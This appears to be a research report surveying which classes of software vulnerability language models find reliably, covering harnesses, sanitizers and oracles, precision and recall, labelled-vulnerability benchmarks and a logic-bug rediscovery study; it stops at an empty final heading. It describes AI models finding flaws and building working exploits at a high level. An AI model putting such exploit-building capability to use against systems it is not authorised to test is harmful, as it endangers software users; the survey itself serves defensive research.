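# Which classes of software vulnerability language models find reliably, and which they still miss

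## Five kinds of vulnerability and how a report of one is checked

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program, or in its design, that lets someone do what the program should prevent, such as reading another person's files or shutting down a server. Security researchers have long looked for these mistakes by reading code and by using fuzzers, which feed a program millions of random inputs and detect crashes. More recently, they have also used large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model can read source code, guess where a mistake might be, run the program to test the guess and write up the result.

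By 2026 language models were finding vulnerabilities in some of the most heavily examined software in the world. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had identified thousands of vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Totals like these combine very different kinds of mistakes, and a model that is good at finding one kind may be poor at finding another. Much of the research concerns five classes, which differ in their causes and in how people confirm that a reported flaw is real.

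### The five classes

A memory-safety bug is code that reads or writes memory it should not. For example, if a program sets aside room for ten names but copies in as many as the user types, an eleventh name overwrites whatever is stored next to the list. This is called an out-of-bounds write. Another common form is the use after free, in which code keeps using memory after the program has given it back. The languages C and C++ leave it to the programmer to avoid both, and operating systems and browsers are written largely in these languages.

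Code has a logic flaw when it runs without crashing but breaks a rule it was meant to follow. For example, a file-sharing site may check that a visitor has logged in but not that the requested file belongs to that visitor. The site then gives the file to the wrong person without any error. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) uses the more common name, logic bugs, and defines them as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules, or invariants, that govern how software should work. Many logic bugs don't affect security. matklad's *Finding Bugs* (2026) describes an old version of a text-searching library that returned only the last letter of "zabb" for a pattern that matched the whole word.

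A race appears only when concurrent operations run in a particular order. MITRE's *CWE-362* gives the example of a bank account that holds 100. A request to transfer 80 reads the balance and stalls, and a request to transfer 1 then reads the same 100. The first request saves a new balance of 20, the second overwrites it with 99, and the account has 80 more than it should.

In a timing leak, the time a computation takes reveals part of a secret. For example, a keypad might compare the typed code with the correct one digit by digit and stop at the first mismatch. It would refuse every wrong guess, but take slightly longer when the first digits are right. A timing leak is a kind of side channel, which is a leak through some effect of a computation other than its output.

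A design error is a flaw in a protocol or cryptographic scheme itself, so it is present even when the code implements the design correctly. For example, if a garage remote sends the same signal at every press, anyone who records the signal can play it back and open the door.

The labels in public databases only partly match these classes. The Common Weakness Enumeration, or CWE, is a numbered list of weakness types hosted by MITRE, a US non-profit. Use after free is CWE-416, and a race is CWE-362. A CVE number identifies one specific known vulnerability. For example, CVE-2026-4747 is a memory error that Mythos Preview found in the FreeBSD operating system.

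One flaw can fit several labels. According to MITRE, a race can lead to a use after free, and several of the real cases in its entry happened this way, when two operations overlapped and one kept using memory that the other had released. Whoever files such a case may record either the cause or the symptom, so a count of races based on labels is probably too low. The OpenBSD bug also fits more than one label. Its symptom is a write through a null pointer, which crashes the machine, but part of its cause is a check that tested the end of a range and not the start. Logic flaws are scattered across MITRE's list. *Antaeus* (2026), a system for finding them in C and C++ code, took its test cases from CWE-284 (improper access control) and CWE-200 (exposure of sensitive information), but many logic flaws fit neither category.

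### Finding a flaw, exploiting it and finding it again

Finding a vulnerability means showing that it exists, while exploiting it means using it to gain something an attacker wants, such as control of the machine. A model can be good at finding vulnerabilities but bad at exploiting them. Claude Opus 4.6, the model that Carlini and colleagues used for comparison, turned the flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in the same experiment. But Mythos Preview also found flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger over a network, and after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them because the kernel's layers of defence prevented it.

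This report is about which classes of vulnerability models find, but exploits still matter as evidence because a working one settles most doubts about whether a flaw is real. The researchers say they might have judged the FreeBSD flaw unexploitable from the source code alone, because a standard protection normally blocks attacks of that type. The exploit showed that the protection did not apply there.

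A model finds a flaw reliably if most of its runs on the same code turn it up, and occasionally if one run in dozens or hundreds does. Paying for more runs can partly make up for a low success rate. If a single run has a 1% chance of success, a hundred independent runs have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and three hundred have a 95% chance. These figures hold only if the runs are independent, and extra runs don't help when a model misreads the code the same way every time.

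Reports of individual finds usually don't show how reliably a model finds that kind of bug. The OpenBSD bug came out of a thousand runs that cost under $20,000 in total. The run that found it cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight. They also pointed parallel runs at different files, so the thousand runs were not all attempts at the same bug and can't be used to calculate a success rate.

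### Harnesses and oracles

Models that search for vulnerabilities work inside a harness, the software that gives them code, tools and instructions and checks their reports. Carlini and colleagues used a simple one that puts the program and its source code in an isolated container and asks the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model first rates each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting bugs, and the search starts with the most likely files. At the end, a fresh copy of the model reads each report and judges whether the bug is real and worth attention.

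CERT Polska (2026), Poland's computer emergency response team, describes a harness that gives the model a narrower job. Ordinary Python code makes the decisions, including when to call the model and when to stop. The model filters data, writes test programs and classifies crashes, and it also watches the whole process for signs of trouble, such as a sudden drop in the amount of code that the tests reach. With set-ups this different, any result belongs to a model and a harness together. (People who work on fuzzing also say "harness" for the small program that passes random inputs to the function under test. "Driver" is the less confusing word for that.)

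How a report is checked depends largely on whether the harness contains a bug oracle, an automatic check that says whether a run of a program exposed a bug. The standard examples are sanitizers, which developers build into a test version of a program to stop it at an invalid memory access or similar error. Simon Fraser University's *Fuzz Testing and Sanitizers for Security and Hardening* lists several that come with the Clang compiler, including Address Sanitizer for memory errors and Thread Sanitizer for faults between concurrent threads. Address Sanitizer spared Carlini and colleagues most of the work of judging memory bugs. They sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs found with Opus 4.6, and all 112 proved to be real.

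A sanitizer can correctly report an invalid memory access even when the product has no bug. *FalseCrashReducer* (2025) deals with crashes that are the fault of an automatically written driver, which calls a function with arguments that the function cannot properly handle. Sanitizers also cannot detect errors in code that the test never ran.

### Why rare flaws make for false reports

Two numbers describe how well a search went. Recall is the share of the vulnerabilities present that the search found. Precision is the share of reported vulnerabilities that are real. Lecture notes from POSTECH (2026), a South Korean university, give them as

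precision = TP / (TP + FP)  and  recall = TP / (TP + FN),

where TP is the number of real flaws reported, FP the number of false reports and FN the number of real flaws missed.

When few functions are vulnerable, a model with modest error rates can still have low precision. In an invented example, a program has 1,000 functions, 10 of them vulnerable. A model with 80% recall reviews them all and flags 8 of the 10. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 990 sound functions, or about 50. Only 8 of its roughly 58 reports are real, so its precision is about 14%. This is because there are 99 sound functions for every vulnerable one. With the same recall and false-positive rate, precision would be 94% on a test set where half the functions were vulnerable. To reach 50% precision on the original program with the same recall, the model could wrongly flag only about 0.8% of the sound functions.

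Now suppose the harness accepts a report only if the model supplies an input that trips a sanitizer, and the model does this for 6 of the 8 real flaws and none of the false ones. Reviewers then receive 6 reports, all real, but recall falls to 60% because the model could not trigger two of the real flaws it found. For a class with no such check, the harness might have another copy of the model read each report. If the second copy keeps 90% of the real reports and discards 80% of the false ones, the results improve a good deal, but reviewers still spend more than half their time on false reports.

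| Check on the reports | Real reports left | False reports left | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | about 50 | 14% | 80% |
| Second reading by a model | about 7 | about 10 | 42% | 72% |
| Input that trips a sanitizer | 6 | 0 | 100% | 60% |

*Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) describes a case of the second reading. The software, part of an Intel technology for isolating virtual machines, needs so much setup that the reviewers did not expect a model to trigger the bugs it found. They asked Google's Gemini to search each part several times, merged the duplicates, and had the model validate every report several times before a person looked at it. They ran the validation outside the original conversation because a model seemed unlikely to revise a conclusion within the same one. A new conversation may help with that problem, but it does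 less to correct a misunderstanding that every copy of the model shares.

Precision in practice can be far above 14%. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that a scan of 281 open-source projects had produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities by May 22, 2026. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726, or 90.8%. Anthropic says it sent the most severe findings to reviewers first, so this is not a random sample, and the rate among the other 21,119 could well be different. In an update on Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software, Anthropic says the bottleneck is the human work of sorting, reporting and patching.

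Recall is much harder to measure, because nobody has a list of the flaws still hidden in a real program. Regehr and Livinskii, in *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool*, had the same problem with a tool that checks compilers. They could inspect every false alarm, but a missed alarm left nothing to inspect, so they created pairs of functions they knew to be different and checked whether the tool reported the difference. Category Labs, which works on the Monad blockchain, sees little reason to believe that models have found most of the bugs, even in code where they have done well. In Category Labs' own trials, formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check software, found bugs that leading models had missed.

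### The oracle argument

With an oracle, the model can test each guess before it moves on, and the harness can discard false reports. One hypothesis is therefore that models do best where checks are automatic, and that their coverage falls as checks become harder to automate.

Hellerstein (2026), in *No Room for Bugs*, distinguishes bugs that break rules every program should follow, such as memory safety, from bugs that break rules specific to one program, such as that every voter can vote only once. A toolmaker can write the check for a universal rule once and use it everywhere, but someone has to supply the specific rules for each program. This distinction helps explain why the classes might differ.

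Memory-safety bugs are the easiest to check, because a sanitizer catches them in any program that can run under one. Races come next. General tools exist for some of them, but a test has to produce the right ordering of events, and MITRE notes that testing from the outside will miss a race whose window is very narrow. Testers can widen the window by adding delays. Antithesis, a testing company, quotes the developers of the SQLite database on a bug they could reproduce only by writing special test code to force the circumstances in which it occurs. In the bank example, a sanitizer would detect nothing wrong even if the two requests collided, because every memory access is valid, so a tester would also need a rule about balances.

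A timing leak causes no crash or wrong output, so a tester has to compare the timing of many runs or use a constant-time checker, which looks for places where the path through the code or the memory it accesses depends on a secret. The rule against such dependence applies almost universally, but someone must first mark which values are secret.

Checking a report of a logic flaw requires a stated rule for what the software must not do. Once someone has written that rule down, the check can be as automatic as a sanitizer. *How To Fuzz for Logic Bugs?* (Drescher, 2026) shows how much work this takes. Modern browsers keep each website's data in a separate process. Drescher and colleagues added small patches to the browsers to build two oracles that detect violations of that separation, and random testing with them exposed four bugs in Chrome and Firefox. *SEMSAN* (Sanft and Toffalini, 2026) lets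 analysts catch violations that existing sanitizers miss by writing small programs that watch events in the operating system's kernel and check them against security rules.

Sometimes one rule can reveal bugs in a whole family of programs. *Automated Discovery of Test Oracles for Database Management Systems Using LLMs* (2025) describes such a rule for logic bugs in databases, which return wrong results without any error. A query for all rows should give the same result as three queries combined, one for the rows where some condition is true, one for those where it is false and one for those where it is unknown. If the results differ, the database has a bug, and nobody needs to know the right answer to detect it. In smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move digital money, a loss of money can also reveal a bug.

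Design errors, the last kind, call for a formal model or a proof. *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?* (Wayne, 2019) distinguishes formal specification, writing down precisely what a system should do, from formal verification, proving that the system is correct. It notes that people apply both to abstract systems as well as to code. *An AI wrote its own TLA+ invariant* (2026), a post on a personal blog, gives an example involving a bug in etcd, a data store for clusters of servers. A language model wrote a specification in TLA+, a language for describing how systems behave, and a separate program called a model checker confirmed a sequence of events that violated it. Cryptographic schemes may have no such tool. When Anthropic found an attack on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures, it consulted academics to confirm that the finding was valid.

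### The rival hypothesis

The case against this ranking is that models can recognise the purpose of code, while fuzzers cannot. According to Carlini and colleagues, Mythos Preview can reliably distinguish what code is meant to do from what it actually does, so it recognises that a login function should admit only authorised users even when the code contains a way around that restriction. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a similar view from the researchers who ran Anthropic's logic-bug study, who hold that models can infer the intent of code and its invariants, and so form and test hypotheses about logic bugs. If so, a missing oracle matters less than the ranking implies, and models may find flaws that older automatic tools could not.

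Some results fit this view. VentureBeat describes a flaw that Claude found in a compression algorithm. Tests could miss it even after running every branch of the code, because only a particular sequence of operations triggers it, and random inputs almost never produce that sequence. *LogicHunter* (2026) used a model as the oracle for three frameworks for building AI agents and uncovered 40 new bugs, 32 of them silent failures. Existing test generators, using their own oracles, found none. Part of that gap comes from the choice of target, because the frameworks are written in Python, where memory errors hardly ever occur.

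But inferring intent can also mislead a model. Imperial College London's *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes image-processing code in which one function checks that two colour formats match. The check looks sound, and a model that only reads the code marks it as secure. However, the function makes an exception for a wildcard value, and the vulnerability depends on that exception. The model picked up the programmer's intention, which was sound, but not the flaw in the code. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of 83 studies, warns of the same problem when models act as judges, because an oracle that relies only on a model's own knowledge can be wrong with no signal that it is.

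Several groups have tried having the model supply the rule or the proof and a tool check it. *LLM-Based Invariant Testing for Software Functional Bugs* (2026) has a model write partial rules from a library's documentation, then tests the library against them. Since the rules are unproven, a violation is only a candidate bug until a developer confirms it. Anthropic did something similar with popular Python libraries such as NumPy and Pandas. Its agent found hundreds of potential bugs, which the researchers laboriously reviewed to avoid sending maintainers false reports. *Mizzle* (2026) is stricter and would require the model to attach to each report a step-by-step derivation, in a formal logic for concurrent programs, of how the bug occurs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) takes the opposite approach and starts from proofs of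 security. It reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found long-hidden bugs in the process. Such work weakens the ranking somewhat, because if models can write the missing checks, how hard a class is to check may change from year to year.

The two hypotheses predict different results. If finding logic flaws depends on having an oracle to check against, a stronger model without one should improve little, and giving it one should help a lot. If it depends on inferring intent, stronger models should find more flaws even without an oracle. Some results don't clearly favor either hypothesis. In Anthropic's tests, models found more logic bugs once researchers told them the rule, which could mean that the models had lacked the rule more than the check.

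Counts of published finds cannot show which kinds of vulnerability models find most reliably, because researchers choose where to look. Carlini and colleagues say they concentrated on memory-safety bugs partly because these are easy to verify and partly because their team has long experience with them. That choice would be expected to produce a record full of memory errors even if the model were just as good at finding broken rules.

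## Tests on code with labelled vulnerabilities

Researchers can avoid this problem by testing models on vulnerabilities that are already public. They know which flaws the code contains, so they can count the ones a model misses and calculate its recall for each class. Most of these tests draw on CVE records. A record often links to the change that fixed the flaw, so researchers use the code just before that change as the vulnerable version and the code just after it as the fixed version. The model has to classify the code as vulnerable or not, and in some tests also locate the flaw and identify its CWE type.

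The fixed version matters because a model that called everything vulnerable would have perfect recall. Several recent tests therefore score pairs, giving credit only if the model flags the vulnerable version and clears the fixed one. Tossing a coin for each version would get 25% of the pairs right.

### Visible data flow and missing checks

Sun and Meng (2026), in *DREA*, assembled 100 such pairs from Python projects, covering 48 CWE types. Their harness, also called DREA, divides the work between two models. The stronger one, the planner, reads a function and proposes what might be wrong with it. It then has a smaller model look up details in the rest of the repository, such as who calls the function or where the program checks permissions, and revises its hypothesis after each answer. The harness got 42% of the pairs right with DeepSeek-V3.2 as planner, 34% with GLM-4.7 and 30% with GPT-5.2.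 Given only the function, the same models scored between 19% and 26%, no better than random guessing.

The results varied widely by type of flaw. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the harness got 69% of the pairs right for cross-site scripting (CWE-79), in which a website displays a visitor's text without neutralising any script it contains. It got 71% right for code injection (CWE-94), in which a program runs a user's text as code. Scores for improper access control (CWE-284) ranged from 0% to 20%, depending on the planner.

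In the first two types, data flows from an input to a dangerous operation, and both ends of that path appear in the code. An access-control flaw is often a missing check, so there is no suspicious line to find, and the model has to infer that a check is needed.

One of Sun and Meng's examples comes from a Python package that manages drafts of records. Its function for publishing a draft looked safe because it first called a permission check. But it did not pass the draft to the check, so the program checked only whether the user could publish in general, which anybody could by default. DREA found the flaw by comparing this function with those for reading, editing and deleting a draft, elsewhere in the repository, which all passed the draft to the check.

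Sun and Meng also checked whether correct verdicts came with correct explanations. They had another model, GPT-4.1, compare each explanation of a real flaw with the CVE description and the fix. Between 26% and 55% of the correct "vulnerable" verdicts came with a wrong explanation. DREA with DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged 80 of the 100 vulnerable functions but correctly explained the flaw in only 36. Two security researchers checked 50 of GPT-4.1's judgements and agreed with nearly all of them.

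When the models got the reason wrong, they frequently blamed "insufficient input validation", whatever the actual flaw was. That complaint applies to almost any function, because most functions take some input that they could check more strictly, but it doesn't explain a missing permission check. Even on flaws officially labelled improper input validation (CWE-20), the harness got only 14% to 29% of the pairs right, probably in part because a model can make the same complaint about the fixed version.

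With DeepSeek-V3.2, the harness processed 37% more text on the flaws it missed than on those it found, so more searching did not solve the problem. Sun and Meng conclude that the models' reasoning limits them more than a lack of information does.

The figures for single vulnerability types come from very few cases. At most seven pairs involved CWE-284, so its score of exactly 20% must be one pair out of five, which is compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 62%. The 71% for code injection is five pairs out of seven, which is compatible with 36% to 92%. These ranges overlap, so the contrast between visible data flow and missing checks needs support from other tests.

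### Searching whole projects

In DREA's test, the models were told which function to examine. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*. They gave each tool a whole project and the type of flaw to look for, and counted a vulnerability as found only if the tool reported the right place in the code. Their test used 265 known vulnerabilities of eight CWE types in C, C++ and Java.

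The researchers compared two general coding agents, Codex (running GPT-5.4) and Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4.6), with five specialised research systems that call a language model at fixed points in an analysis. They also ran four traditional analysers, including CodeQL, which apply rules written by people and use no language model. The table gives the recall of the two agents and of the best traditional analyser for each type of vulnerability.

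| Type of flaw | Known cases | Codex | Claude Code | Best traditional analyser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory leak, C/C++ (CWE-401) | 50 | 68% | 80% | 6% |
| Use after free, C/C++ (CWE-416) | 25 | 40% | 36% | 0% |
| Null pointer dereference, C/C++ (CWE-476) | 35 | 63% | 46% | 34% |
| Path traversal, Java (CWE-22) | 49 | 76% | 90% | 33% |
| Command injection, Java (CWE-78) | 11 | 18% | 45% | 18% |
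| Cross-site scripting, Java (CWE-79) | 28 | 50% | 64% | 4% |
| Code injection, Java (CWE-94) | 17 | 41% | 88% | 12% |
| Resource leak, Java (CWE-772) | 50 | 78% | 90% | 10% |

The agents did well on path traversal, in which a user-supplied file name leads outside the permitted folder. This is a data-flow flaw, so the result fits DREA's result. The agents did poorly on command injection, which is also a data-flow flaw, but 11 cases are too few to say much.

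Leaks complicate this contrast. A leak is also something missing, because the program takes memory or opens a file and never releases it, yet the agents found between 68% and 90% of the leaks. Hellerstein's distinction between universal rules and rules specific to one program may explain the difference. Every program should release the memory and files it uses, but only the record-management package has a rule about who may publish which draft.

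Use after free had the lowest recall of the three C and C++ types, even though memory-safety bugs are the easiest to confirm automatically. This test scored reports only on whether they named the right place, and did not require a crash. Much of the success with memory bugs elsewhere may have come from sanitizers rather than from skill at reading code, but this is a guess, because Li, Jiang and colleagues did not compare the agents with and without a sanitizer.

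### Why the agents missed bugs

Codex missed 44 of the 110 vulnerabilities in C and C++, and Claude Code missed 45. For each agent, Li, Jiang and colleagues traced 40 of the misses to two causes: the agent did not identify what one of the project's own functions did, or it did but never examined the place where the program called that function.

One memory leak that both agents missed was in a Linux file of more than 17,000 lines. The vulnerable code called a Linux-specific function to allocate memory for a certain kind of message but, under one condition, returned early without releasing the memory. Both agents searched the file for functions that allocate memory, but neither recognised this one, so they never considered the leak. The bugs that the agents missed tended to be in larger files than the ones they found.

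To check this explanation, the researchers gave the tools a list of each project's functions for allocating and releasing memory, and repeated the test on the C and C++ memory leaks. Recall rose from 68% to 90% for Codex, from 80% to 96% for Claude Code, and from 6% to 56% for CodeQL. Lack of this information therefore explained most of the leaks the agents had missed. Similarly, in Anthropic's tests on logic bugs, models found more once researchers told them the rule.

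Other misses came from misreading the code. In the image-processing program ImageMagick, Claude Code classified a function as safe because it released some memory near its end, but the function could return before reaching that line.

The harness also made a very large difference. With GPT-5.4, RepoAudit, one of the specialised systems, found 2 of the 110 vulnerabilities in C and C++, while Codex found 66. RepoAudit has the model describe paths through the code in a set format and then processes these descriptions with fixed rules, while Codex lets the model decide where to look next. A low score in a test like this may therefore be a poor measure of the model's ability.

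Li, Jiang and colleagues also ran the tools on current versions of 24 projects and parts of projects to see how many reports were false. Of Codex's 44 reports, 9 were false, and of Claude Code's 131, 103 were false. Codex first judged every tool's reports, including its own, which is a reason for some caution. The researchers checked 621 of its judgements by hand and agreed with 94%.

### Use after free, races and access control

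*VULPO* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tests models on many types of flaw in C and C++, including races, which were outside the scope of the project-scale study. The researchers gave each model a function together with related code, such as the functions up to two calls away. They compared several large general models with VULPO-4B, a small model they had trained to explain vulnerabilities. The training rewarded a correct verdict, and gave a larger reward if the model also pointed to the right code and explained the cause.

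All the models had fairly high recall on buffer copies without a size check (CWE-120) and on integer overflows (CWE-190), in which a calculation produces a number too large for its storage. These flaws tend to involve a recognisable operation. Recall varied more between models on use after free, double free (releasing the same memory twice) and races. VULPO-4B had the highest recall on all three, well ahead of the large general models. Every model, including VULPO-4B, did badly on access control.

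Use after free is harder than a buffer copy because the model has to follow an object through its whole life, often across several functions. One of the examples is a Linux driver for Asus keyboards. A function changes the brightness of the keyboard light while holding a lock, which prevents other code from interfering. It then schedules some work for later. If somebody unplugs the keyboard before that work runs, the driver may have released the memory that the work needs. The lock makes the code look safe, but it protects only the change of brightness. VULPO-4B noticed that the scheduled work happens after the function has let go of the lock. (The official label is use after free, although the flaw is also a race.)

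Models therefore did badly on access control in two tests that differ in language, method and the models used, which makes the result from DREA's five pairs more believable. The specially trained model led on use after free and races but still did badly on access control. Rules about memory and locks are much the same everywhere, so a model can perhaps learn them from bugs in other programs, but it can't learn one project's permissions that way.

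VULPO-4B got 23% of the pairs right in a single attempt and 54% right at least once in eight attempts, so it solved many pairs only some of the time. If every pair had been equally hard and every attempt independent, eight attempts would have solved about 87% (1 − 0.774⁸). The actual figure was lower, evidently because the model solved some pairs often and others almost never.

### How the design of a test changes the score

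The same answers can score well or badly depending on what counts as correct. Li, Yu and colleagues used three criteria to score 6,560 answers that DeepSeek-R1 had given about vulnerable code. The model called the code vulnerable in 84% of them and named the right CWE type in 29%. The share that identified the actual cause also works out at about 29%, but these were partly different answers, because some had the right type with a wrong explanation and others the reverse.

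Traditional tools' detection rates drop even more under strict scoring. Flawfinder, which searches for calls to risky functions, flagged 204 of 984 vulnerable samples but pointed to the actual flaw in only 16.

The amount of code a model sees also matters, but more code doesn't always help. In DREA's test, DeepSeek-V3.2 got 19% of the pairs right from the function alone and 26% from the whole file. When it could browse the repository by itself, it got 24% right and wrongly flagged 64% of the fixed functions. The score reached 42% only when a second model did the browsing and reported back. Sun and Meng suggest that the model working alone had too much raw code to deal with, though using a second model may also have helped.

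*SecLens* (Halder, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 406 tasks from 93 projects. Half the tasks contained a vulnerability and half contained the fixed code. The models received a hint about the category of flaw and either the function alone or tools for reading the repository. Every model that took both versions scored lower with the repository. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 48% to 46% of the available points, and GPT-5.4 from 40% to 31%. However, the two versions were not equally demanding, because only the repository version also asked for the location of the flaw.

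SecLens ranks authentication failures as the hardest of its eight categories and memory safety as one of the easier ones. The best F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 0.585 for authentication and 0.690 for memory safety. This comparison is weak evidence that models find visible flaws more reliably than missing checks.

F1 depends on the share of tasks that are vulnerable. The published scores of Claude Haiku 4.5 imply that 13 of the 38 authentication tasks and 11 of the 20 memory-safety tasks contained a flaw. A program that always answered "vulnerable" would therefore score about 0.51 on authentication and 0.71 on memory safety. The best model scored somewhat higher than this on authentication and slightly lower on memory safety.

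The same scores imply that Haiku 4.5 found 12 of the 13 authentication flaws but also raised 19 false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6 found none of the flaws. Haiku was probably quick to call code vulnerable and Opus slow to do so, since two models from the same company are unlikely to differ so much in their understanding of authentication.

### How wording changes the verdict

Whether a model calls code vulnerable also depends on how the prompt is worded. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same code several times and changed only the text around it. Some prompts began with a statement that recognising safe code keeps development running smoothly, and others with a warning that a missed vulnerability could lead to a security breach. On C and C++ code, average recall was 25 points lower with the reassuring sentence. The gap was 21 points for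 GPT-5.2 and 14 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The reassurance caused nearly all of the gap. With the warning, recall was about the same as with a neutral prompt, perhaps because models already treat missing a vulnerability as bad. Telling the models that an earlier scan had found the code safe or vulnerable also affected their answers, as did describing the code's author. Most models found more flaws in the same code when the prompt attributed it to a newly hired junior developer rather than a senior security engineer, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 tended slightly the other way.

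None of this made the models better at telling vulnerable code from safe code. When recall rose, false alarms rose by about as much. With the prompts that described the author, precision stayed between 49% and 55%. Flagging functions at random would have given 50%, because half of the C and C++ functions were vulnerable. Two studies that use different prompts can therefore report quite different recall for the same model and flaws.

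The description of the author shifted recall by an average of 17 points for flaws that Shahriar and colleagues thought required reasoning, including use after free, and by 9 points for flaws they thought a model could recognise from a pattern. They put races and double frees in the second group, whereas Li, Yu and colleagues describe both as needing a lot of reasoning, so the grouping depends partly on the researchers' judgement. A small shift also doesn't show that a model handles a class well. If a model almost never reports races, changing the wording can't lower its recall for them by much.

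### Labels, memory and missing classes

The labels can be misleading. A fixed function no longer has the documented flaw but may contain others, and DREA's test counts a correct report of one of those as a false positive. The project-scale study had the same problem when it measured precision on known vulnerabilities.

How researchers choose cases may also favour some classes. Sun and Meng used only fixes that changed existing functions and left out those that added new ones. This makes the pairs cleaner, but developers may well repair a missing permission check by adding a new function, and the test would exclude those cases.

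Models may also remember the answers, because the vulnerabilities in these tests are public and their descriptions and fixes may have been in the training data. Li, Jiang and colleagues read the sessions and found no sign that the agents relied on CVE records, but a model can remember a fix without mentioning it. Li, Yu and colleagues ran their test on 31 pairs newer than the training data of every model involved. The models ranked in much the same order as before, which suggests that memory does not explain the differences between them. The 31 pairs were too few to repeat the comparison for each class.

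Older benchmarks had worse problems. According to Halder and colleagues, PrimeVul's developers reported that F1 fell from 68% on an earlier dataset to 3% on their own, from which they had removed duplicates. This result predates 2025 and is weak evidence about current models, but it is a good reason to distrust high scores on old datasets. *SoK* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 149 papers on AI and code and found that leaks between training and test data were still a recurring problem. It also notes that the datasets cover only a small part of the more than 940 CWE categories and are weighted heavily towards C and C++. Changes that leave a flaw in place, such as renaming variables or adding code that never runs, can also make a model miss it.

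The DREA and VULPO teams had an interest in the outcome, since each tested its own system on a benchmark it had built. Li, Jiang and colleagues tested systems that other people had built and got much worse results. One of these systems, KNighter, uses a model to write new rules for a traditional analyser, based on past fixes. It found none of the 110 vulnerabilities in C and C++.

None of the studies reports separate results for timing leaks. SecLens has a category for cryptographic failures but gives only one score for all of them. Design errors hardly fit this kind of test, because the labels depend on a fix to particular code, and a flaw in a protocol may be present in every correct implementation.

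The models tested are also no longer the best available. The VULPO comparison used models from 2025, and the other tests used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and others of about that age or older. None included Mythos Preview or anything newer. Current models would probably find more of the same flaws, but nobody has shown whether they have improved equally on use after free, races and access control.

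## Rediscovering known logic bugs

Anthropic's study of logic bugs, published in December 2026, tested newer models, including Mythos 5.2. A model got credit only for producing an input that made the program misbehave, which is stronger evidence than a verdict. According to Pogorelec, the researchers used 21 logic bugs that became public between 2016 and 2026 and that developers had since fixed. Nine were in the SQLite database, eight in image-png, a Rust library for PNG images, and four in compression tools (three in zstd and one in Brotli).

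The model received the source code from before the fix, but not the fix, and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. After each run, a grader tested these inputs on both the unpatched and the patched version, and counted the bug as found if any input made the two behave differently. Each method had three runs per bug and needed only one success.

The patched version therefore served as the oracle, which works only for bugs that have already been fixed. The model didn't see the grader's results during a run, so it had to decide for itself whether an output was wrong.

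The researchers tried every method in two settings. In the blind setting, the model had to infer from the code which rule the program was supposed to follow. In the informed setting, the researchers told it the rule.

### Four ways to search

In agentic code review, the model reads the source code, follows whatever looks suspicious and writes inputs to test its guesses.

In an informal correctness proof, the model tries to argue step by step that the code always follows some rule, such as that a decompressor never produces more data than the file's header specifies. If the argument fails at one step, that step is a likely place for a bug. The proofs are informal because no program checks them, unlike the proofs in Anthropic's work on 123 open-source libraries.

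The other two methods each combine a model with an older kind of tool. In the fuzzing method, the model supplies checks for a fuzzer to use, as Antipov (2026) explains in an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*. The other method uses symbolic execution, which runs the program with unknowns in place of real data and collects the conditions along each path through the code. If the path to a bug requires x > 10 and 2x = 30, a solver works out that x must be 15. However, the number of paths grows very quickly, and thirty independent branches allow more than a billion.

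The table shows how many of the 21 bugs Claude Mythos 5 found with each method.

| Method | Blind | Informed |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13, of which the engine confirmed 2 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

The table lists 13 bugs under symbolic execution, but the model found them by reading the source code before the engine ran. Reading and reasoning therefore produced nearly all the successes in the table. Anthropic concludes that the simplest methods worked best.

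### Inferring the rule and finding the violation

Mythos 5 nearly always found the violation when it had the rule. Without the rule, it missed about half of the bugs using code review and more than half using proofs. For this model and these bugs, inferring the rule seems to have been harder than finding where the code broke it.

This gap is very unlikely to be luck. Both settings used the same bugs, so a rise from 11 to 20 means code review found at least nine bugs only with the rule and at most one only without it. If the rule made no difference, a split that uneven would happen at most about 1% of the time. But the difference between 11 for code review and 8 for proofs could easily be chance.

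The rule helped more with proofs than with code review, perhaps because a proof needs a statement to prove. A model that picks the wrong statement may prove it correctly without revealing anything about the bug.

But by supplying the rule that the code broke, the researchers also showed the model where to look. A program like SQLite has to follow a very large number of rules, and a model might be able to state them all and still not check the right one in the time it has. A fairer test of inference would give the model a long list of the program's rules that includes the broken one. If it still found about 20 bugs, the difficulty would be working out the rules, whereas a result of about 11 would mean the difficulty was choosing which to check.

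The fuzzing result helps decide between the two hypotheses about why coverage differs. According to the oracle argument, logic flaws lack an automatic check. In the informed setting, the model could turn the rule into such a check, yet fuzzing still found only one bug. With the same rule, code review found 20 bugs, up from 11. The rule was evidently more useful to a model reading the code than to a tool testing outputs.

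### Why fuzzing did so badly

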